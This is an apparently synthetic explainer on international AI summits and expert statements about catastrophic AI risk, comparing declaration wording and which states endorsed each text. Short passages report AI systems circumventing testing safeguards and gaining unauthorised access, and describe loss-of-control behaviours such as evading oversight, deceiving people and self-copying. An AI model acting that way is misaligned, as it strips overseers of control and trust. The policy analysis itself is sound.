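# International AI safety summits and cross-national expert statements on extreme AI risk

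## What the summits and expert statements are

Since 2023, governments have met at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and the UK ran the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. France and India ran the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Every summit so far has produced a text for governments to endorse. Over the same period, scientists, company heads and public figures have signed warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or, in the starkest version, human extinction.

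### Frontier AI and extreme risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and also covers narrow systems, built for one kind of task, that could do similar harm. The companies that made promises at Seoul adopted almost the same wording but left out the narrow systems, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Both definitions change as the technology advances, so a promise about "frontier" models covers different systems each year, and a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it now. Neither definition sets a test score or an amount of computing power, so developers and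 governments have to judge for themselves which models count.

An extreme risk is a risk of catastrophe on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Most of the length of the summit texts goes to other subjects, including privacy, bias and jobs. The passages on catastrophe cover two ways it could happen.

One risk is deliberate misuse, in which a person or group uses a model to do harm they could not otherwise do. At Bletchley, governments singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Ministers at Seoul were more specific, stating that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons (text reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). "Meaningfully" implies a comparison with what the same group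 could do using a search engine and a library, which is hard to make in practice.

The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. This can happen without a malicious user. The Seoul ministers listed some ways a system might escape oversight: getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying or adapting itself without human approval. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls loss of control "hypothesized" in its account of a 2026 scientific report. Some of the behaviours involved are no longer hypothetical. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), national leaders wrote that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. These incidents fall far short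 of a permanent loss of control, but they are relevant to how likely one is.

### Four kinds of text

News coverage tends to run the summit texts and the warnings together, but they come from different people and carry different weight.

A declaration is a text, not legally binding, that leaders or ministers jointly endorse on behalf of their governments. At Seoul the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed a short declaration, and the next day ministers of 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer one. Officials draft the text beforehand. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes this process for the Paris summit of February 2025. In November 2024 the European Commission told member states that it intended to endorse the summit's statements, which would take the form of a "non-binding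 instrument". On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. The Commission then showed drafts to a working party of member states at three meetings in January, took written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened.

No court can enforce such a declaration against a state, so joining one late is easy. New Zealand added its name to the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the meeting. The New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) describes even its attached projects as voluntary, and some as "voluntary and non-binding".

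Voluntary commitments are public promises by companies or governments that no court or regulator enforces. Each company speaks only for itself. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East accepted at Seoul. These rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer or government has said it will take a stated action. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework explaining them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, a highly cited computer scientist at the University of Montreal, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said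 regulation would have to accompany them.

In the same press release, Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called these thresholds "red lines". The two terms are better kept apart, because a red line is a behaviour or use of AI that signatories want to rule out altogether, while a company that reaches a threshold may add safeguards and carry on.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that do some of the testing of advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK government told Parliament after the Bletchley summit that it had launched the first in the world. Several institutes have since changed their names, often dropping the word "safety". The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

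A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that governments commission and independent experts write. The governments at Bletchley asked for one, and its latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated one member of its advisory panel. The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content, so nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the findings. As summarized by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

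The UN now has its own assessment, from a 40-member panel co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. They too declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the panel's evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. An assessment has no legal force, and its influence depends on whether officials trust it.

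Researchers sign expert statements in their own names, not on behalf of a state. The best known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released in May 2023. The signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists a job title beside each name, which identifies the signatory but does not commit the employer. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, and their companies took on no obligation. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Their stated aim was to create common knowledge, so that experts who worried about such risks in private would learn how many others did too.

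Some expert statements are much longer. Researchers connected with a conference in Singapore published one on safety research priorities, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates to 8 May 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is its successor.

A few texts fit more than one of these categories. The Paris statement of February 2025 is a declaration, but the copy with signatories, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists a university and an AI company alongside China and the Vatican. The Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate document on safety and security in which both states and companies make promises. Its list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*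 (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the following day, lists nine states and nine companies.

### Signing a sentence and measuring opinion

People cite all of these texts as evidence of "consensus", which can mean two things. Negotiated consensus is wording that everyone in a group has accepted. Measured agreement is how widely people in a field share a view, based on a survey or literature review.

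Suppose that 20 AI researchers meet for two days and all sign this sentence: "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and governments should prepare for it." A pollster then asks 1,000 of their colleagues how likely such a catastrophe is. In this invented survey the answers come out as follows:

- 150 put it below 1%
- 350 put it between 1% and 5%
- 300 put it between 5% and 20%
- 120 put it above 20%
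- 80 do not know

The unanimity of the group of 20 is consistent with the wide spread of views in the field, because the sentence they signed contains no number. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% and another who puts it at 40% can both sign it in good faith. Readers also cannot tell from the signatures who declined the invitation, so all 20 could come from the 120 most worried colleagues or from anywhere in the range.

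Both the survey and the signed sentence count as evidence. The survey's results depend on how the pollster words the question and who replies, and respondents don't have to defend their answers in public. The signed sentence is good evidence that some informed people hold a view firmly enough to endorse it publicly, but poor evidence of how many do.

When many governments endorse a statement, it may be only because the drafters removed whatever anyone objected to, which is a reason to read the wording before counting the names. But states mostly have to work with each other's official positions, and agreed wording gets reused. The leaders at Seoul built explicitly on Bletchley, and the Paris Call cited the Seoul company commitments two and a half years after the companies made them.

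### Main events, March 2023 to December 2026

The first entry in the table is a letter signed by Elon Musk and many people working in AI, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2023). The entries for the G7 (a group of seven large advanced economies), the UN dialogue and Shanghai are based on Tanner and colleagues. The later count for the September 2026 call by national leaders comes from *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

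| Date | Place | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Online | Expert statement | Open letter seeks a pause in AI development |
| 30 May 2023 | Online | Expert statement | Hundreds sign one sentence on extinction risk |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU recognise a potential for "catastrophic" harm |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Expert statement | Chinese and Western scientists propose red lines |
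| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU back cooperation on safety science |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | Voluntary commitments | 16 companies promise safety frameworks with thresholds |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul | Declaration | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU describe severe risks |
| January 2025 | Online | Scientific assessment | First full International AI Safety Report appears |
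| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | Declaration | More than 50 states endorse the Paris statement; the US and UK do not |
| 8 May 2025 | Singapore | Expert statement | Researchers publish shared safety research priorities |
| September 2025 | New York | Expert statement | Signatories ask governments to agree red lines by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Online | Expert statement | Open letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence |
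| 3 February 2026 | Online | Scientific assessment | Second International AI Safety Report appears |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi | Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorse a text centred on access and development |
| 15–17 June 2026 | Évian | Declarations | G7 leaders adopt nine texts and meet AI executives |
| 1 July 2026 | Online | Scientific assessment | UN scientific panel publishes its preliminary report |
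| 6–7 July 2026 | Geneva | UN meeting | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states |
| July 2026 | Singapore | Expert statement | Researchers issue new safety research priorities |
| 17–20 July 2026 | Shanghai | Founding agreement | 29 countries sign up to create a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 21 September 2026 | Online | Declaration | Leaders of 20 countries (21 a day later) and the European Commission call for mandatory testing |
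| 23 September 2026 | New York | UN meeting | Security Council discusses AI |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris | Declaration and voluntary commitments | States and companies sign the Paris Call |

How far do these texts show that experts and governments agree about extreme risk, and what have companies and states done differently because of them?

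## What the four summit declarations say

Officials finish most of a summit declaration before the summit starts. The host government picks a theme and writes a draft, other governments send comments over several weeks, and the host softens or cuts wording the others will not accept. Each government then decides whether to endorse the resulting text. Leaders can still decline to sign at the summit, but they rarely change it.

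### From draft to endorsement

On 4 September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, the UK published five objectives for it, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). By 16 October, it had circulated a draft declaration to the attendees. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October, a week before the summit.

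The EU's member states approved the Paris text by written procedure, a vote by correspondence. Every delegation voted in favour, and the vote closed on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The New Delhi text was ready even earlier. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the revised draft sent to member states on 10 February 2026, nine days before governments endorsed the declaration. The final version differs only in a few spelling and grammar corrections. The draft ends with the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" for the names of the endorsing countries. The member states' ambassadors were due to consider approving the text on 18 February, the day before the endorsement, according to the title page of the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on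 behalf of the Union* (2026).

The host must either keep each contested phrase and risk losing signatures, or drop it and weaken the text for the governments that wanted it. Jessica Galissaire, who said she was familiar with this kind of diplomacy, told Euronews (2025) that drafting among so many countries "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes". Leaked drafts from Bletchley and Paris show which phrases were dropped.

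### Bletchley, November 2023

The British draft of 16 October was blunter than the text governments adopted. The passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted contain the word "dangerous" four times. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* does not contain it and uses milder words such as "harmful" and "significant". Both texts include "catastrophic", the word that Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, was pushing other countries to accept. The draft had "significant, even catastrophic, harm" and the final text has "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is if anything slightly stronger.

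The passage on loss of control changed more. The October draft contained a warning that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". In November governments settled on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want from it. The draft wording describes a system working against the people who run it. The adopted wording could also cover a delivery robot that misreads an instruction, so a government that considered power-seeking AI a fantasy could still sign it.

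The adopted text kept deliberate misuse but gave it less emphasis. The draft described misuse and loss of control as the sources of the most significant frontier risks, whereas the adopted text says only that "substantial risks may arise" from them.

Governments set themselves an agenda with two parts. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and they would build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country would write its own. They also backed an international research network and agreed to meet again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the declaration, including in the promise to do something about frontier risks, where countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". No country undertook in this text to pass a law, test a model or stop a company from building one. (Some of the governments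 and companies present agreed on testing in a separate document.)

The British hosts recorded the bolder ideas from the meeting in the Chair's Summary, which they issued in their own name without needing anyone else's approval. Several participants wanted to put the existing voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Others suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, with "gates" that it would have to pass before release. Participants also discussed government testing early in a model's training and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They agreed to return to these ideas at the Korean and French summits. The Seoul ministers took up thresholds, which resemble the gates, but the presumption of danger and the off-switch do not appear in any later summit declaration.

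The Bletchley Declaration also omits the word "extinction", although the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI five months earlier. None of the four declarations covers military AI. A footnote in the AI Action Summit text that the EU circulated before the Paris summit limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

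### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea dropped the word "safety" from the summit's title and widened the theme. President Yoon Suk-yeol, who chaired the leaders' session by video, argued for AI that was innovative and inclusive as well as safe, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They promised to support AI safety institutes and, in an annex, to encourage cooperation between them on testing methods and shared data. Their declaration refers to "the broad range of risks from AI" but does not mention catastrophe, misuse or loss of control.

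The ministers who met the next day were much more concrete. Their statement, as published by the Australian Government, is still the most specific text on extreme risk from any of the four summits. It covers the two dangers described earlier, help with chemical or biological weapons and escape from human oversight, precisely enough for a testing team to use.

The ministers wanted to judge a model's capabilities "in context and without appropriate mitigations", which would mean testing it with its safeguards switched off. If the model could then help a small group make a nerve agent, it would count as a potential severe risk even if the public version refused every such request. The next question would be whether a determined user could get around those refusals.

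The ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to escape oversight. Capability is what the model can do when a tester pushes it, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A model might be able to deceive its testers but never do so, so evaluators have to look for both. The wording also restored much of what the British had lost at Bletchley. A model that manipulates people and copies itself without permission is close to the influence-seeking system of the October draft, though the ministers described only its behaviour and avoided suggesting that it wants anything.

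Governments recognised their role in managing the risks of frontier models within their borders and in promoting outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which risk becomes severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. This is the easiest promise in the four texts to check because its target date was less than nine months away.

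The Seoul ministers' examples of severe risk omit cyberattacks, which were a special concern at Bletchley. The ministers also did not agree on what a government would do about a model that crossed a threshold. The companies had gone further on that point in the promises they made the day before.

### Paris, February 2025

The governments that met in Paris issued no thresholds, and their statement neither proposes any nor sets a timetable for doing so. Transformer's *Leaked* pointed out this gap before the summit, when the newsletter published a draft of the statement dated 30 January.

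Drafts obtained by journalists show that the hosts scaled back follow-up in general. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, reports that an early version included a commitment to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary promises from Bletchley and Seoul. In the adopted text, governments merely "note" those promises. The drafters had made that change by 30 January, since the leaked draft already contains the weaker sentence. They also removed the mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that ambitions on human rights, job protections and the environment had shrunk too.

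After that the text changed little, apart from one sentence. In the 30 January draft, governments took note of discussions about AI governance in other international bodies. In the EU's copy of 7 February, they had instead "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, which implies that some work had been done. The version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada has the January wording again. Either the hosts restored the old sentence at the last moment or two versions were circulating at once.

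The adopted statement has six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without excessive market concentration, the future of work, sustainability and international cooperation. "Safe" appears in a list of adjectives with "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The word "risks" occurs once, where the signatories promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. They do not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or misuse. They also leave out the scientific report that the Bletchley governments had asked for, although its first full edition had just appeared.

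Several of the promises are practical, if modest. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI. Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, supported a network of observatories on jobs, and reaffirmed that they would start a dialogue and a scientific panel at the UN. Nick Moës, of the policy organisation The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, criticised the draft for containing nothing concrete on technical research or government testing.

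### New Delhi, February 2026

India organised its declaration around seven pillars, or "chakras", and attached at least one project to each. This table condenses the full text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Pillar | What governments acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses for other countries to copy |
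| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a store of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

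The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. Governments "take note" of most of the projects, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without promising to join or pay for them. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) concluded that the declaration contains principles but no means of holding anyone to them.

The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "misuse", and its signatories do not refer to Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. The text also does not mention misinformation, surveillance or new pathogens, although an AFP report in the Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, described it as cautious about such dangers. The closest reference is a clause under the third pillar, in which governments agree that understanding AI's "potential security aspects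 remains important".

The drafters may have removed the word "safety" on purpose. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, describes how a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. It suggests that outside pressure softened parts of the text, but does not name the source. The draft of 10 February already had the new name. DGA Group also notes that "inclusivity", a theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, is missing from the text, and reports that the EU withheld support for some projects because it thought they duplicated UN work.

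### Severe risk in all four texts

The next table shows what the texts say about severe or catastrophic risk, from the first British draft to the New Delhi declaration. Words in quotation marks are from the texts.

| Text | Scale of harm | Misuse | Loss of control | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley draft, October 2023 | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "potential intentional misuse" | Systems may seek influence and "reduce human control" | Develop metrics and tools for safety testing |
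| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "potential intentional misuse" | "unintended issues of control" | Build shared evidence and write national policies |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | "broad range of risks" | Absent | Absent | Support cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "severe risks" | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Capability or propensity to "evade human oversight" | Seek proposals on thresholds before the French summit |
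| Paris statement, February 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Keep addressing risks to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recognise a voluntary store of tools and benchmarks |

The wording on extreme risk became more precise between Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' meeting, as governments moved from a general warning to describing behaviours that could be tested for. By the end of January 2025, it was absent from the Paris draft. No government withdrew the earlier statements, but the later hosts did not repeat them. The promise about thresholds lapsed, and the text does not explain why.

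The New Delhi clause about security seems to echo a sentence from Bletchley. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". The New Delhi clause also begins with "deepening our understanding", but "risks" have become "security aspects", and "especially urgent" has become "remains important". The resemblance could be a coincidence, since diplomats often reuse stock phrases, but the clause looks more like the Bletchley sentence with its content removed.

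A phrase missing from a declaration is better evidence of what governments could agree to write than of what they do. Some of the testing work continued. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the renamed American institute still convenes the international network of counterparts whose work the drafters cut from the Paris statement.

### From safety to action to impact

The hosts wanted different things from their summits. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI policy and to influence how other countries regulated AI. France wanted investment, and the day before the Paris summit President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI infrastructure. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* describes this as part of an attempt to make Europe a leading developer of AI. India also used its summit to attract capital, and two Indian conglomerates, Reliance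 and Adani, pledged a combined $210 billion, according to DGA Group.

The change of theme began before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Eight months earlier, South Korea had put innovation and inclusivity on a level with safety, and the leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". Trump's return reinforced the change. Hersey reported that the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and said that he had come to talk about opportunity.

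A slower cause was the growing number of countries involved. Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate. Brookings found that much of the world wants to take part in AI and fears being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. A finance minister with that worry would value a text about access more than one about thresholds. Even the governments and experts at Bletchley had disagreed about which risks should come first. The Chair's Summary records that some participants argued AI's wider social effects might themselves urgently threaten democracy, human rights and equality.

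The hosts defended the new themes with two arguments, which are not equally good. The first concerned evidence. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer. A commentary on eTrade for all, a trade and development site, similarly called Paris a "leap forward" from speculative long-term risks to tangible ones. Transformer objected at the time that evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems was mounting. Bouverot's claim looks weaker now, after the real-world incidents that national leaders cited in September 2026.

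The argument from development is stronger, because a country can take the danger of catastrophe seriously and still need computing power, trained staff and models that work in its own languages. India's declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, told Brookings that opening the summit to the public was a deliberate attempt to democratise it. The development argument justifies adding access to the text, but it doesn't explain why risk had to be removed. The governments at Bletchley addressed both catastrophic harm and helping developing countries build AI capacity, and so did the ministers in Seoul.

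Those who saw a retreat argued mostly from the summits' original purpose. TIME described the summits as having begun as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, and on that view Paris failed at its main job. RUSI, a British defence think tank, complained in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the Paris programme had no slot for the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for the summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that loss of control was discussed in Paris, but at side events, and that leaders preferred to talk about speeding up while models had become far more capable since Bletchley. DGA Group saw the same division in New Delhi, where people discussed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control on the margins but their leaders mostly avoided them in public.

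Critics who had never wanted the summits to focus on catastrophe were also unhappy. Claire Fernandez of EDRI, a European digital rights group, told Hersey that the Paris summit "completely ignored the local and global harms of AI". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the New Delhi text "another round of generic voluntary promises". Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, argued that both summits had turned from governance and safety towards innovation and the promotion of national AI champions, and that civil society groups in New Delhi were outside the main discussions.

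The declarations are strong evidence against the idea that the summits replaced speculative harms with present ones. At Bletchley, governments listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues needing attention. In Paris, they listed human rights, gender equality and consumer protection. The New Delhi Declaration contains none of these words. Catastrophic harms had already been dropped in Paris, and New Delhi dropped present harms too, leaving adoption, skills and infrastructure.

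India could fairly reply that governments can also deal with harm outside a declaration. Nine days before governments endorsed the New Delhi text, India announced domestic rules on deepfakes, with three-hour takedown deadlines. DGA Group counts these among the strictest in the world. The rules bind companies operating in India, which no summit declaration does. But they do nothing about dangerous models built in other countries, and that risk was the original argument for holding an international summit.

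### Geneva, June 2027

The Swiss summit will take place in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is to host the next one, according to DGA Group. The Geneva summit will be the first in the series since the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in the same city in July 2026.

Outside groups and researchers have made many suggestions to the Swiss. DFRLab wants the next phase to turn broad principles into shared norms. It would give much of that work to the UN dialogue and its scientific panel, which could propose compatible safety frameworks and testing criteria for national regulators. Alanoca and Okolo are more concerned with who takes part. They ask for civil society groups to help design the agenda, for dates that do not keep some regions away (the New Delhi summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan), and for money to help participants with visas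 and the cost of staying in one of the world's most expensive cities. DGA Group expects future hosts to face pressure to show results from the New Delhi projects. The Trusted AI Commons had not yet launched publicly when DGA Group published its briefing.

On extreme risk, the main question is whether the Swiss summit's declaration will repeat the Seoul ministers' language. Repeating it would take little drafting, since 27 countries, including Switzerland, and the EU have already agreed to it. If Switzerland follows earlier hosts' schedule, governments will decide before the summit opens, probably by the second week of June.

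## Who attends the summits, who signs and who refuses

The number of governments endorsing a summit declaration rose from 28 at Bletchley in 2023 to about 90 in New Delhi in 2026. For extreme risk, the total matters less than whether the United States and China both endorse the declaration. Together they control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Within the summit series, they have endorsed the same text only twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi.

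### Attendance and endorsements

Bletchley and Seoul each produced two main texts from governments, one from a small group of leaders and one from a larger group. Paris and New Delhi produced one each.

| Text | Countries invited or present | Endorsed by | US | China | UK | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
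| Bletchley testing statement, 2 November 2023 | At least 11 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No, though present | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | At least 10 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | At least 19 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No, though present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Over 100 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
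| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | About 118 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund by 24 February | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows cover the same ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) and *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) both list them. The figure of 19 for the Seoul ministers' sessions is a minimum, because Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) lists only the main participants. The attendance figure for New Delhi comes from The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

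The countries that attend a summit are not always the ones that endorse its statement. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists New Zealand as a guest, but New Zealand was not among the original endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists Chile as an endorser, but Chile is not on the guest list. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement six months later.

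Published counts of signatories to the Paris declaration range from 58 to 73. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, and AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives 61, citing the French presidency. The 73 entries in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) include UNESCO, the company Hugging Face and Estonia twice. The Prime Minister of Canada published the cleanest copy of the declaration, which lists 58 countries and two regional bodies.

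The New Delhi figures are easier to reconcile because the count rose as more countries joined. On 21 February 2026 India announced 88 endorsers, which Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) broke down as 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bangladesh then joined, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers. Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The often-quoted total of 91 is therefore 89 countries and two organisations.

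### China at Bletchley and in Seoul

On 19 September 2023 James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed that Sunak's government had invited China. News had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which the researcher denied. Cleverly said Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations", according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*.

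Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that China used technology for repression and that no reasonable person expected it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Some critics of China agreed with him. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP, saw a risk that Chinese officials would learn what everyone else was doing and then go their own way, but he didn't want to shut them out before the conversation had started.

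The government compromised by inviting Chinese officials to the first day but not the second, which was for "like-minded" countries. An article in China Daily, a state newspaper, called this exclusion "ludicrous" given China's leading role in AI, and blamed American objections.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November, and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), his ministry later confirmed that he also attended the second day's meeting, although the British hosts had left China off the list of participants and Wu was missing from the group photograph. China did not back the testing statement that came out of that meeting, and the ministry declined to explain why. It is unclear how far China took part in drafting the statement.

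Sunak told reporters that people who had said Britain would never get an agreement with China were wrong. China did sign the declaration, though it committed its signatories to very little. Inviting China may also have had a longer-term effect. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that China's leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley since the summit, and that concern about catastrophic risks had grown among Chinese AI experts.

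The Seoul hosts again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussion on safety, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the endorsers of the statement on developing risk thresholds. The announcement gives no reason. A Chinese company was among the 16 that had made safety commitments the day before, which included a promise to set such thresholds.

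### The American and British refusals in Paris

The US gave no formal reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. The closest it came was JD Vance's speech at the summit. He put growth ahead of safety and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", the BBC reported. He also attacked cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said would chain a country to "an authoritarian master", according to the German broadcaster DW. Neither objection addresses a specific sentence in the Paris statement, which imposes no regulations. Vance seems to have objected to the summit's general direction, including its support for international governance.

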